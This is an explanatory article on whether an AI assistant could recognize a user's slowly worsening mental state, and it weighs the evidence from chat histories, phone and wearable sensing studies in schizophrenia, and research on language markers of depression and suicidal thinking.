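# Recognizing a worsening mental state across a long relationship with an assistant

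## What gradual deterioration looks like to an assistant

Many people use the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for months or years to draft letters, fix code, plan meals or ask about a rash. Some of them become mentally ill in that time. Depression often develops over weeks, and delusions (false beliefs that no evidence shifts) and suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan) can too. Some people tell the assistant outright, but others do so late or never, and any signs of the illness are then in messages about something else.

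Deterioration means a lasting worsening of a person's mental state relative to that person's own earlier state. A friend or family doctor who suspects it can consider the person's face and voice and remember how they were a year ago. An assistant has only text, which users write when they feel like it and which is mostly about other things. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 766 people who donated their ChatGPT histories and filled in a depression questionnaire. Mental health was the topic of 3.1% of conversations among people with few or no symptoms, and of 5.7% among people with at least moderate symptoms.

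### Three separate questions

Discussions of the subject often treat three questions as one: whether a message expresses a crisis, whether the person is depressed now, and whether the person is getting worse.

Whether someone is depressed and whether they are getting worse are separate questions. A woman whose severe depression has held steady for two years is not getting worse. A man who was cheerful in March but by June sleeps badly and avoids his friends is getting worse, though he may not meet any threshold for depression. A message about wanting to die could come from either of them, from someone who was well last week, or from a novelist working on dialogue.

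Most public testing of assistants concerns the first question. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published the largest independent test of this kind in August 2026. Its researchers simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models, and automated judges scored the replies for 14 behaviors. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they handled obvious crises much better than older models. They did worse when the distress appeared within a practical task, such as writing a farewell note or a story that resembled the user's own situation. Axios' *Study* (2026), a news report on the evaluation, mentions similar research, which found that the leading chatbots are getting better at handling overt signs of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods.

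Sehgal and colleagues worked on the second question. Their participants filled in the questionnaire only once, so the data can be used to compare people with more and fewer symptoms, but not to tell who was getting worse and who was recovering.

There is more argument than measurement on the third question. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by Google researchers, asks the reader to imagine a user who raises signs of mental trouble ten times. Ten times in one conversation may be curiosity about the subject, but once a week for ten weeks is more worrying, even though the amount of text is about the same. A model that gauges time by the volume of text will treat the two cases alike. The studies it cites for poor temporal reasoning in language models date from 2023 to 2025, and current models may well do better, but no model can tell the two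 cases apart if it receives no dates with its messages.

### Six messages over three months

In this invented example, one user sends an assistant the following messages, scattered among a few dozen others about spreadsheets and train times.

- 3 March, 12:40. "Help me plan a birthday dinner for eight on Saturday? Two vegetarians, and my sister claims to be allergic to coriander (she isn't)."
- 9 March, 18:15. "I need a polite way to get out of Thursday football for a few weeks. Work's busy."
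- 2 April, 23:50. "Easy dinners for one that don't make much washing up?"
- 5 April, 01:30. "Can you make this email to my manager sound less like an excuse, I missed the deadline again."
- 11 May, 03:40. "is it normal to sleep nine hours and still be tired"
- 2 June, 04:10. "tell my sister i can't come saturday. say whatever sounds right"

No sensible assistant would raise an alarm at any one of these messages. People skip football and miss deadlines, and most adults have asked why they are tired. But the six messages are more worrying when read in order. The writer goes from hosting eight people to cooking for one, and then turns down a sister. The first messages are sent at lunchtime and later ones at four in the morning. After the small joke about coriander there are no more jokes, and by June the writer no longer cares how the message to the sister is worded.

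Sehgal and colleagues make the same point about real histories, where a user who discloses more, asks for more support and comes back month after month may look ordinary turn by turn, although the pattern is visible across the whole history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes signals that are subtle, spread across messages or buried in ordinary talk. To catch them, the company uses safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI built these notes for acute danger, meaning suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and none of the six messages seems likely to prompt one.

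The series could also have an ordinary explanation. If the user took a second job on night shifts in March, that would account for the football, the solitary meals, the hours, the tiredness, the slip at the day job and the missed Saturday. Nothing in the six messages rules this out, so they support at most a suspicion that the user's mental state is worsening.

### Signs and their ordinary explanations

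The kinds of sign open to an assistant are few, and each has explanations that involve no illness.

| Sign | What might change | Ordinary explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | More questions about sleep, tiredness, loneliness or failure | A psychology course, worry about a friend, a work of fiction |
| Wording | More "I" and "me", more "always" and "never", shorter and flatter sentences | A more personal subject, typing on a phone, haste |
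| Time of day | Messages drift past midnight | Shift work, a new baby, travel across time zones |
| Frequency | A marked rise or fall in use | A deadline, a new job, a new feature in the product |
| Withdrawal from other people | Fewer friends mentioned, more requests for help with excuses | A move to another city, a busy season, a habit of using the assistant only for work |
| Silence | No messages for weeks | A holiday, a rival product, recovery |

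Time of day is a typical example of how weak these signs are. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, people with at least moderate symptoms began 14.2% of their conversations between 11 at night and 5 in the morning, compared with 9.7% for the rest. The difference is real, but many healthy people also write at night. The researchers could not establish why people wrote at those hours, and they list insomnia, anxious rumination, loneliness, caring duties, shift work and personal routine as possible reasons. Some of these are harmless and others are close to being symptoms, so even knowing the correct reason would not always show whether someone's mental state was worsening.

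The number of conversations looks like an even weaker sign. Participants in the study with fewer symptoms averaged about 246 conversations each, and those with more symptoms averaged about 238. But among people with at least six active months, mental health recurred more in the group with more symptoms, who had more months in which it exceeded 5% of their conversations.

Silence is the hardest sign to use because the assistant has no text to interpret. Weeks without messages could mean that someone has recovered and lost interest in the assistant, or that they have stopped getting out of bed. A similar problem arises while the person is still writing because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, a user who mentions no psychological symptoms may still have them.

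Four signs are much stronger evidence than one if they arise independently, but often they don't. A single night job can change the hour at which someone writes, their wording, their topics and their social life, so an assistant that treated these as four separate warnings would be counting one fact four times. All the figures above also compare different people with one another, so they cannot show whether a given person's night-time messages increase as that person's depression deepens. That would require measuring within-person change, meaning how someone differs from their own past.

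### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

In the invented series the assistant receives only hints, but sometimes the family gets the hints and the assistant is told directly. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had left a job as a public health policy analyst in Washington and spent the summer of 2024 traveling. That fall she told her parents she was anxious and sleeping poorly, which they attributed to her job search. By Thanksgiving she was worse and, according to her mother, Laura Reiley, used the word depression for the first time. She died by suicide in early February 2025.

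Reiley told NPR that the family, her daughter's closest friend and her daughter's therapist had not known how bad things were. Months later the friend looked through Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, in which Rottenberg had confided her suicidal thoughts to a therapist persona called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended the 988 crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called it.

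Her parents saw indirect signs, along with an ordinary explanation that was reasonable at the time. She made direct statements to ChatGPT. Because those statements already answered the first of the three questions, better inference from faint cues was not the main thing missing from her conversations. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that AI tools do not provide it. The case is relevant to slow decline in one respect. A person can hide a worsening state from everyone close to them and still write about it to an assistant for months, so the assistant's record may be the fullest one that exists.

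### How many users show signs

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). They cover the share of weekly users, and the share of all messages, that showed signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column of the table applies the weekly user shares to one billion users because OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly audience above that number in September 2026.

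| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week, at one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show signs of more than one kind. In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved, and it does not seem to have published newer ones. In August 2026, NPR still used the 0.15% figure, applying it to an assumed 900 million users to get about 1.35 million people a week. Both that total and the last column of the table depend on the shares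 having stayed the same while the models and the user base changed, which nobody outside the company can check.

How a mental health conversation is defined matters at least as much as the size of the audience. The medical information service epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations, in which 0.21% involved an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem and 4.90% had any mental health content. Both figures come from the same conversations and the same classifier, but they differ by a factor of 23.

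OpenAI's numbers also cover only one week at a time and include only signs that the company's system could find in the text. Someone like the writer of the six messages would not appear in any row. No one knows how many users are slowly getting worse without showing such signs.

### Questionnaires and measures of accuracy

Researchers testing whether text reveals depression need a separate measure of depression to compare the text with. They usually use the PHQ-9, the nine-question version of the Patient Health Questionnaire. Each question covers how often a person has had one symptom over the past two weeks, such as low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness, trouble concentrating, or thoughts of death or self-harm. Answers run from "not at all" (0 points) to "nearly every day" (3 points), so totals run from 0 to 27.

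| Score | Severity |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Minimal |
| 5–9 | Mild |
| 10–14 | Moderate |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe |
| 20–27 | Severe |

The PHQ-8 omits the question on suicidal thoughts, so its maximum score is 24, but its severity bands are otherwise the same. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) notes that the missing question is a critical indicator of severity. On both versions, researchers commonly treat a score of 10 or more as indicating at least moderate symptoms, though the score measures symptoms and is not a diagnosis.

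The cutoff works for identifying who is depressed now, but it is a poor way to track change. Someone who goes from 2 to 9 has worsened a great deal but stays below the cutoff, while someone who goes from 9 to 10 has barely changed but crosses it.

Four measures describe how well a detector performs against such a cutoff. Sehgal and colleagues trained a statistical model to pick out, from the participants' language alone, the 195 people of their 766 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Their published rates allow a rough reconstruction of the counts:

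- *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that a detector flags. The model flagged about 95 of the 195, or 49%.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Of the 571 people below the cutoff, the model left about 387 alone, or 68%.
- *Positive predictive value*, or precision, is the share of alarms that are correct. The model raised about 279 alarms and 95 were right, which makes 34%. Flagging people at random would have been right about 25% of the time, because a quarter of the sample scored 10 or more. Where a condition is much rarer than that, this measure drops steeply.
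- *AUC* is the chance that a detector scores a random case above a random non-case. Say two depressed people receive scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and two others 0.5 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, the depressed person has the higher score in three, so the AUC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The model's AUC was 0.591, which Sehgal and colleagues judged too weak for screening. That result also applies only to the second question. To compute any of the four measures for deterioration, researchers would have to define a true case as a person who got worse, and establishing that takes at least two questionnaires from the same person, some time apart.

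## What phone and wearable sensors reveal before a relapse

Some people with schizophrenia have been assessed repeatedly over time. The illness causes delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, and it often returns in episodes called relapses. A psychiatrist who sees a patient every month can roughly date a relapse. If the patient's phone has been logging movement, location and screen use, researchers can then check the preceding weeks for changes.

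Digital phenotyping means measuring behavior and mental state from data that phones, wearables and online activity produce. In *Digital Phenotyping for Monitoring Mental Disorders*, Bufano, Laurino and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive data, which a device collects without effort from the patient, from active data, which are the patient's answers to questionnaires.

### From raw signals to an unusual day

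The phone logs its coordinates, its acceleration, when its screen turns on and, in some studies, the number and length of calls and texts. Software then condenses each day's data into a few dozen features, such as hours at home, distance traveled, number of people texted and hours slept. No sensor in a phone measures sleep directly, so Henson, D'Mello and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia*, estimated it from location, movement and screen use. They acknowledge that a phone left on a table for several hours can make its owner seem to be asleep.

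The next step is to compute each person's baseline, which is the usual level and variation of each feature, and measure how far each day departs from it. Suppose a woman sleeps 7.5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour. If her sleep follows a bell curve, about two nights in three fall between 6.5 and 8.5 hours. A night of 4.5 hours is three standard deviations below her average, and a departure that large in either direction happens by chance on about one night in 370. For a man who averages six hours with a standard deviation of two, the same night is unremarkable because it is less than one standard deviation below his average.

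Detectors usually test several features together. Researchers choose a probability cutoff and call any day that falls below it an anomaly. An anomaly is only a day that was unusual for that person, so a flight to a wedding could also produce one.

### Three small studies

Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia through digital phenotyping*, followed 17 patients at a Boston clinic for up to three months. Anomalies in mobility and social behavior were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse than at other times. Only a few patients relapsed, so one or two people could account for much of the increase.

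Henson and colleagues reported how well anomalies separated people who relapsed from people who did not, using data from 63 patients and 27 healthy volunteers. They found 1,006 single anomalies, too many to be useful, so they looked for paired anomalies, where two kinds of behavior were unusual on the same day. These had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75%.

Those figures count people, and they are less impressive as a forecast than they look. The published rates imply that the method flagged about 24 of the 27 people who relapsed and 16 of the 64 who did not. That is about 40 people, nearly the same as the 39 who had a paired anomaly at any point in the study, so an anomaly apparently did not have to come shortly before a relapse to count as a success. Some people also took part for three months and others for twelve, and those who stayed longer had more time both to relapse and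 to have an anomaly. None of the relapses led to a hospital admission, and most were identified by a clinician who judged that symptoms had worsened or that the patient needed more care. Eleven of the 16 false alarms came from healthy volunteers, many of them students with irregular schedules.

In *Predicting Early Warning Signs of Psychotic Relapse From Passive Sensing Data*, Adler, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2020) used no questionnaires and trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct hourly phone data from periods of relative health. These networks reconstruct unfamiliar behavior less accurately, so a large error marks an unusual day. Of 60 patients, 18 relapsed within the year. The best network flagged a median of 25% of days in the month before a relapse and 12% of other days. A patient with those rates would have seven or eight anomalous days in the month before a relapse, but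 also three or four in any ordinary month.

Results varied widely around that median. The middle half of the specificity values ran from 0.14 to 0.96, and at the lower end the network flagged most healthy days. Adler and colleagues also set each patient's threshold using some of that patient's days before a relapse. A doctor would not have such days for someone who has not yet relapsed while carrying the phone.

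Four patients relapsed more than once, so Adler and colleagues could check whether each person's relapses resembled one another. One man's phone moved less and registered longer sleep before all three of his relapses. Before relapsing, another patient unlocked the phone more often, took more calls and had longer conversations. The researchers regard such patterns as personal signatures and compare them with clinical notes, but the notes sometimes contradict the phone data. According to the notes on the first man's third relapse, he was barely sleeping. A woman's phone picked up more conversations before each relapse, although according to the notes on one of them, she had mostly stopped speaking. The man's phone may have lain idle while he was awake, and the woman's may have picked up other people's voices.

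### The three-site study

Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, tested whether the approach works across countries and cultures. They followed 76 people with schizophrenia and 56 healthy volunteers in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal for an average of 156 days. An app collected location, movement and screen state, and prompted participants to fill in short surveys about mood, sleep, social life, psychosis and medication. A research assistant also assessed everyone monthly. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice.

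After all the data had been collected, software compared each day with the days around it and flagged the most improbable ones as anomalies, using a cutoff of one in 200. It found 188 anomalies, 13 of them in the 30 days before a relapse. Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in that period as at other times.

The published totals are consistent with counting each day three times, once each for survey answers, sensor data and data quality. These entries are the "readings" in the table.

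| Site | Anomalies before a relapse | Anomalies at other times | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9 in 987 readings | 54 in 13,368 | 2.3 |
| Bangalore | 3 in 837 | 97 in 27,795 | 1.0 |
| Bhopal | 1 in 270 | 24 in 18,564 | 2.9 |
| All | 13 in 2,094 | 175 in 59,727 | 2.1 |

If the 188 anomalies had occurred at random, about six would have come before a relapse, so the main finding depends on roughly seven more than chance would produce. Most of them came from Boston. In Bangalore, anomalies were no more frequent before a relapse than at other times, and the result for Bhopal depends on a single anomaly. Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference between the sites, but with counts this small, their test could easily have missed a real one.

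The study's sensitivity of 0.006 isn't comparable to the 89% that Henson and colleagues reported, because Cohen and colleagues divided the 13 anomalies by all 2,094 readings in the months before relapses, as if each reading were a separate case to catch. By that measure, a system that raised exactly one alarm before each of the 23 relapses would score only 0.011. The number of relapses preceded by a warning is more informative. It was at most 13 of the 23, and lower if some relapses had several anomalies.

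For a clinician, the share of alarms that are correct matters more, and here it was 6.9%. The months before relapses made up 3.4% of all readings, so an alarm raised the chance of a relapse within a month from about 3% to about 7%. Months before relapses may well differ from other months, but a relapse was still unlikely after an alarm. At the same rate of alarms, a service that monitored 100 people would receive about 330 a year, of which about 310 would be false.

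That estimate is somewhat too harsh. It includes the healthy volunteers, whom a clinic would not monitor. Anomalies were also 2.78 times as frequent when Cohen and colleagues counted the month after a relapse along with the month before, so some of the "false" alarms came from patients who had just relapsed and were probably still ill. The method may be better at detecting an episode that has begun than at predicting one.

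Cohen and colleagues also built a simpler model from survey answers and demographics. It predicted a relapse 1.5 times as often in months when one occurred as in months when none did. They conclude that adding sensor data made prediction 1.41 times as effective. I put little weight on that number, because the simpler model correctly flagged only one of the 21 relapse months.

### Missing data

Cohen and colleagues received only 57.4% of the passive data they expected and 28.5% of the survey answers. Phones ran out of charge or switched to a low-power mode that interrupts data collection, and some participants may have turned off GPS despite instructions. Surveys require more effort, and people could ignore the reminders, forget them or switch them off. Nobody was paid for using the app. In the study by Adler and colleagues, the typical patient's phone sent no data for about a quarter of the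 hours.

Researchers have to decide how to interpret gaps in sensor data. Adler and colleagues filled most values in empty hours with the average for that hour, which makes an empty day look ordinary. Consistent with this, anomalous days had fewer empty hours than other days, with a median of zero compared with two. They point out that a patient who stops using the phone may be withdrawing from other people, which averages would hide, so they also gave the network a feature recording how much of each hour they had filled in. Among the four patients with repeated relapses, however, empty hours did not help distinguish the anomalous days before a relapse from healthy days.

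Cohen and colleagues instead treated data quality as a measurement, so a sudden loss of data could count as an anomaly. That seems the better choice when people go silent because of their mental state, though a broken charger would also register as an anomaly.

### Newer results, and depression

Smartwatches add heart rate and a more direct measure of movement. Kalisperakis, Karantinos and colleagues (2023), in *Smartwatch digital phenotypes predict positive and negative symptom variation*, followed 35 patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder for up to 14 months and compared each patient's smartwatch data with monthly symptom ratings. When a patient's heart rate rose, so did symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions. Patients' own reports of their physical activity did not track their symptoms. These comparisons were with symptoms in the same month, so they don't show that smartwatch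 data can give advance warning.

Watches and phones have predicted relapse only moderately well. In *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, Smyrnis, Theleritis and colleagues (2024) reviewed wearable and smartphone studies and found a best AUC of 0.77.

By far the best result comes from *Predicting adverse events in schizophrenia using digital phenotyping and machine learning*, in which Heaukulani and Sim report a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.3% for hospital readmissions, emergency visits and clinical deterioration. The data come from 99 patients in Singapore. Researchers followed them for up to six months after they left the hospital, according to *Utility of Digital Phenotyping Based on Wrist Wearables and Smartphones in Psychosis*. If the result holds for new patients, it would considerably change the outlook for predicting relapse. But a model can reach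 such figures by learning to recognize individual patients when their data appear in both the training and test sets, so the result needs to be repeated on patients whose data were not used in training.

Reviewers disagree about how promising these sensors are. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a review from July 2026, is fairly optimistic and mentions a study in which phone data raised the accuracy of relapse prediction to 73%. However, accuracy is a poor measure for predictions of rare events. In Cohen and colleagues' data, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right about 97% of the time. Ricci, Sarni and colleagues (2026), in *Biomarkers for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders*, are more cautious. They searched the literature up to March 2026 and found only two digital studies that met their criteria, one of them by Adler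 and colleagues. They describe the field as in "methodological infancy" and judge that no digital or biological marker is accurate enough for routine use. They also ask whether sensors add anything to regular symptom questions on the same phone, which no sufficiently large study has settled.

Long sensor studies of depression are scarce. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression*, a 2025 review of studies up to 2022, found only nine, among 12,997 articles, that followed diagnosed patients for at least 12 weeks. Only one of the nine could tell worsening, relapse and recovery apart. *Links between self-monitoring data collected through smartphones and smartwatches*, the plan for a one-year study, describes a more encouraging result from one of the nine, in which Fitbit sleep data were associated with worsening depression over the following two weeks.

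Associations like these don't show whether the sensors are worth having. If a patient's mood changes little from day to day, predicting "the same as usual" will already be accurate, and predictions from sensor data have to be more accurate still. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data*, a 2026 study of adults with recurrent major depression, tests this by comparing predictions from up to 12 months of phone and watch data with a simple baseline for each patient, and counting the patients for whom the sensor predictions are better. This seems the right standard for an assistant too, because a system that has only learned who is usually depressed would fail it.

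### What carries over to conversation

Of the lessons from sensor research, the need for a personal baseline applies most directly to an assistant. Ricci and colleagues stress that normal behavior varies so much between people that a model needs a long period of monitoring before it can be calibrated. An assistant would need such a period too, and the baseline would be misleading if the person was already ill when they started using the app.

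Cohen and colleagues also found that no single type of data best predicted relapse in everyone, and patients who relapsed repeatedly in the earlier study changed in different ways. A fixed rule such as "more messages after midnight" would therefore probably miss many people whose decline shows up in other ways.

Daily sampling does not carry over to conversations with an assistant, because it depends on a device that sends data every hour whether or not its owner feels like talking. Cohen and colleagues could calculate that 57.4% of the passive data had arrived because they knew how much a working phone should send. Nobody can say how many messages a person should send an assistant, so a quiet week can't be scored as missing data in the same way.

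A test that compares each day with the days around it is suited to detecting abrupt changes but can miss gradual ones. Someone who sleeps a few minutes less each night and sees friends a little less each month may never have an unusual day, because every day resembles the week before. To catch a gradual decline, a detector has to compare each day with an older, stable period and add up the small differences, as a control chart does.

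## Language associated with depression and suicidal thinking

A control chart adds up small differences in a measurement, such as the hours of sleep or distance traveled that a phone records. In a conversation, the closest equivalent is the share of words of a particular kind. Psychologists have counted such words for more than twenty years to see whether depressed people write and speak differently.

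Most of these studies use a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC. It looks up each word in a dictionary sorted into categories and reports each category's share of the text. In the sentence "I'm sorry, I missed my train again", three of the seven words ("I'm", "I" and "my") are first-person singular pronouns, so that category scores 43%. A short message can easily produce an extreme score like this one, so word counts are more informative for longer texts.

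### "I" words and emotion words

*Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) pooled studies of the three markers researchers had examined most. In the table, d is the difference between the average scores of depressed and healthy people, divided by the standard deviation. AUC is calculated from d, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Marker | Participants | d | AUC | Correlation with severity |
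|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me", "my" | 1,842 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Negative emotion words | 1,149 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Positive emotion words | 1,387 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.21 |

Depressed and healthy people are hard to tell apart by their use of "I" words alone. Negative emotion words separate the two groups better, yet they have the weakest correlation with severity. The two results come from different sets of studies, which may fully explain the discrepancy. World Economic Forum's *People with depression use language differently* (2018) instead reports that pronouns are more reliable than negative words, so it is not settled which marker is better.

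The usual explanation for the pronouns is a theory by the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg. They argue that people turn their attention to themselves after a serious loss, and that those who cannot stop become depressed. The explanation for the emotion words is Aaron Beck's theory that depressed people notice whatever fits their negative beliefs about themselves, the world and the future, and filter out the rest.

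Studies with larger samples have found a weaker link between depression and first-person singular pronouns. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (2017), which included many unpublished results, found a correlation of 0.13 among 3,758 people. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and found a correlation of 0.10, which means depression accounts for about 1% of the variation in how often people say "I".

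Even that 1% isn't specific to depression. The 2019 analysis concluded that frequent use of "I" words is a sign of a general tendency to feel distress. *Notes from the Underground*, a research synthesis on self-reference and personality, found that the use of these words correlated slightly more with neuroticism (0.15) and rumination, or dwelling on one's problems (0.14), than with depression (0.10). An anxious person who has never been depressed may therefore use "I" as often as a depressed person.

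The subject of the writing also matters. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, people with more symptoms wrote more negatively about bad memories, but not about good ones. *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* found a difference for both kinds of memory. When students recalled something sad, 2.0% of the words used by those with symptoms were negative, compared with 1.5% for the others. That is one extra negative word in every 200, or about one in every five 40-word messages to an assistant. Requests about something like a spreadsheet might not show the difference at all.

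### Absolutist words, hopelessness and coherence

Absolutist words, such as "always", "nothing" and "completely", are just as easy to count and have also been linked to depression. The proposed explanation is that they reflect all-or-nothing thinking, which cognitive therapists regard as typical of depression. Tølbøll did not include them, so they have no effect size comparable to those in the table. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (Yeh, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) lists absolutist language among the markers reported in earlier studies, but notes that the direction and stability of such markers vary with the kind of text and the people studied. Counting these words could also mislead an assistant, because users write "nothing happens when I click" and "it always crashes" about software.

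People don't express hopelessness in a fixed set of words, so researchers often use software to find the words they do use. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues used software to group words that tended to occur together in Facebook posts. One group, which they labeled despair, included "begging" and "hollow", and another, labeled worthlessness, included "worthless" and "crap". Both groups were more common in the posts of people with more severe depression, but only among White participants.

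The psychologist Thomas Joiner argues that people come to want to die when they feel that they are a burden to others and belong nowhere. Feeling like a burden is particularly hard to detect by counting words. "They'd manage better without me" contains no negative emotion word, and a word count might even treat "better" as positive.

In *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, Plank and Zlomuzica (2025) measured coherence, or how well the sentences in a post fit together. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar each list was to the next one, to the one after that, and to all the others in the post. Posts that stay on one subject score higher than posts that jump between subjects.

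Disordered thinking is the reason to expect a change in coherence, and psychiatrists associate it more with psychosis and mania than with ordinary depression. Plank and Zlomuzica cite studies in which language-based classifiers detected psychosis or predicted its onset with an accuracy of up to 80 or 90%. Those results are far better than any in the table, but the studies mostly used speech recorded for research or treatment. People writing to an assistant switch topics for ordinary reasons, such as from train times to tax forms, and a one-sentence message has no coherence score.

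A worsening mental state doesn't always make people's writing shorter or flatter. People in a manic episode may talk faster and make more jokes and puns, so an assistant that watched only for a loss of humor would miss the episode.

### Language before a suicidal crisis

Many depressed people never think about suicide, and some people who do are not depressed. A marker of depression is therefore not necessarily a marker of suicidal thinking.

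*Linguistic features of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* reviewed 75 studies, published up to November 2021, that covered 279,032 people with suicidal thoughts or behaviors. Suicidal thoughts were associated with more intensifiers and superlatives, such as "really" and "worst". Suicidal behaviors were associated with more pronouns, nouns and prepositions, and with fewer modifiers and numerals. The two sets of features overlap little, which suggests that a system built to detect suicidal thoughts may not identify the people who will act on them. Most of the features are also grammatical, and these vary with the topic a person is writing about.

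The meaning of these markers depends on the comparison group. If researchers compare suicidal people with healthy ones, any difference in language could be due to depression, anxiety or other distress. To isolate suicidality, they need a comparison group that is equally depressed but not suicidal. To show that a marker appears before a crisis, they need texts written before the crisis. Statisticians call a feature a "predictor" even when they measured it at the same time as the outcome, so the word alone is not evidence that the feature gives advance warning.

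Researchers can use Reddit to look back from a dated event, such as a person's first post in r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (Ahmed, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by Liu and colleagues (2022) to predict from people's earlier activity how soon they would first post there. The concordance index was 0.51. This index is the chance that, of two people, a model gives the higher risk to the one who posts there sooner, so guessing would score 0.5.

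Everyone in that study eventually posted on r/SuicideWatch, so Liu and colleagues could only compare people who posted there sooner with people who posted there later. They had no comparison group of distressed users who never posted there. The date of a first post is also an imperfect marker of when a crisis began, since the writer may already have had suicidal thoughts for years.

Ahmed and colleagues had better results, but they counted a post in any of ten mental health forums as an event. These included r/SuicideWatch, but also forums for ADHD and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so their figures are about seeking support in general. The evidence that ordinary language gives specific and early warning of suicidal ideation is weak, and a system that relied on it would mostly detect distress.

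### Whether the markers change within one person

Nearly all the effect sizes so far come from comparisons between different people. For an assistant, it matters more whether a person's wording changes when their mental state does.

Hartnagel, Ebner-Priemer and colleagues report the most direct test in *Linguistic style as a digital marker for depression severity*. They recruited 30 hospital patients with depression whose treatment included staying awake for 36 hours, which can lift depression within days. For up to 26 days, the patients rated their mood two or three times a day and recorded short videos about how they felt. Across 744 recordings, patients used more negative and fewer positive emotion words when they were more depressed than their own average. Both effects were small, with standardized coefficients of about 0.15.

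"I" words were not significantly associated with depression, but their association with negative mood just met the study's strict threshold. This fits the view that they reflect distress in general.

The average recording in the study contained 38 words, of which fewer than two were negative, and most of the variation in word use was between recordings by the same person. An assistant would therefore learn very little from one short message and would need many to establish a stable baseline. The patients were also answering a question about how they felt, and mood is much easier to detect in those answers than in requests for recipes.

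*The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 735 sessions of text-based counseling with 82 clients, who filled in a depression questionnaire before each session. Negative emotion words increased with the depression score, but "I" words did not. The statistical model did not separate changes in a client over time from differences between clients, so part of the association may come from clients who were more depressed throughout.

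*Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (Brindle, Bonanno and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of people in therapy. A language model rated seven emotions in the messages that 12,043 patients sent their therapists over 12 weeks, and software sorted the patients into two groups by how those emotions changed over time. The group whose messages showed more anger and disgust and less joy had 1.13 times the other group's odds of deterioration, defined as a rise of at least five points on the PHQ-9.

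That ratio is too small to be much use for any one patient. About a fifth of all patients deteriorated, so it corresponds to deterioration rates of roughly 22% in one group and 20% in the other. The messages also came from the same 12 weeks as the outcome, so the emotions may have accompanied the worsening, despite the word "predict" in the title.

Plank and Zlomuzica studied the Reddit histories of 9,164 people who had mentioned being diagnosed with bipolar disorder. They compared posts from 7 to 45 months before the diagnosis with posts from the first months after it, and found wide changes in topics, mood and coherence, beyond those in users with depression or no disclosed disorder. Later, talk of mood symptoms rose and fell in a yearly cycle. This is good evidence that a person's language can change with the illness. But newly diagnosed people naturally write about hospitals and medication,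 and the comparison left out the six months before the diagnosis, when a warning would be most useful. The diagnosis dates were also uncertain, because the method for inferring them was right in only 75% of cases.

Seasonal changes in mood complicate any baseline. If someone's mood is worse every winter, a baseline from July will make an ordinary December look like deterioration.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether language becomes more informative as an event approaches. They followed 6,337 users from forums on everyday subjects such as films and cooking, of whom 766 later posted in a mental health forum. They split each user's earlier history in half and trained a separate model on each half. The concordance index was 0.742 for the earlier half and 0.770 for the later half.

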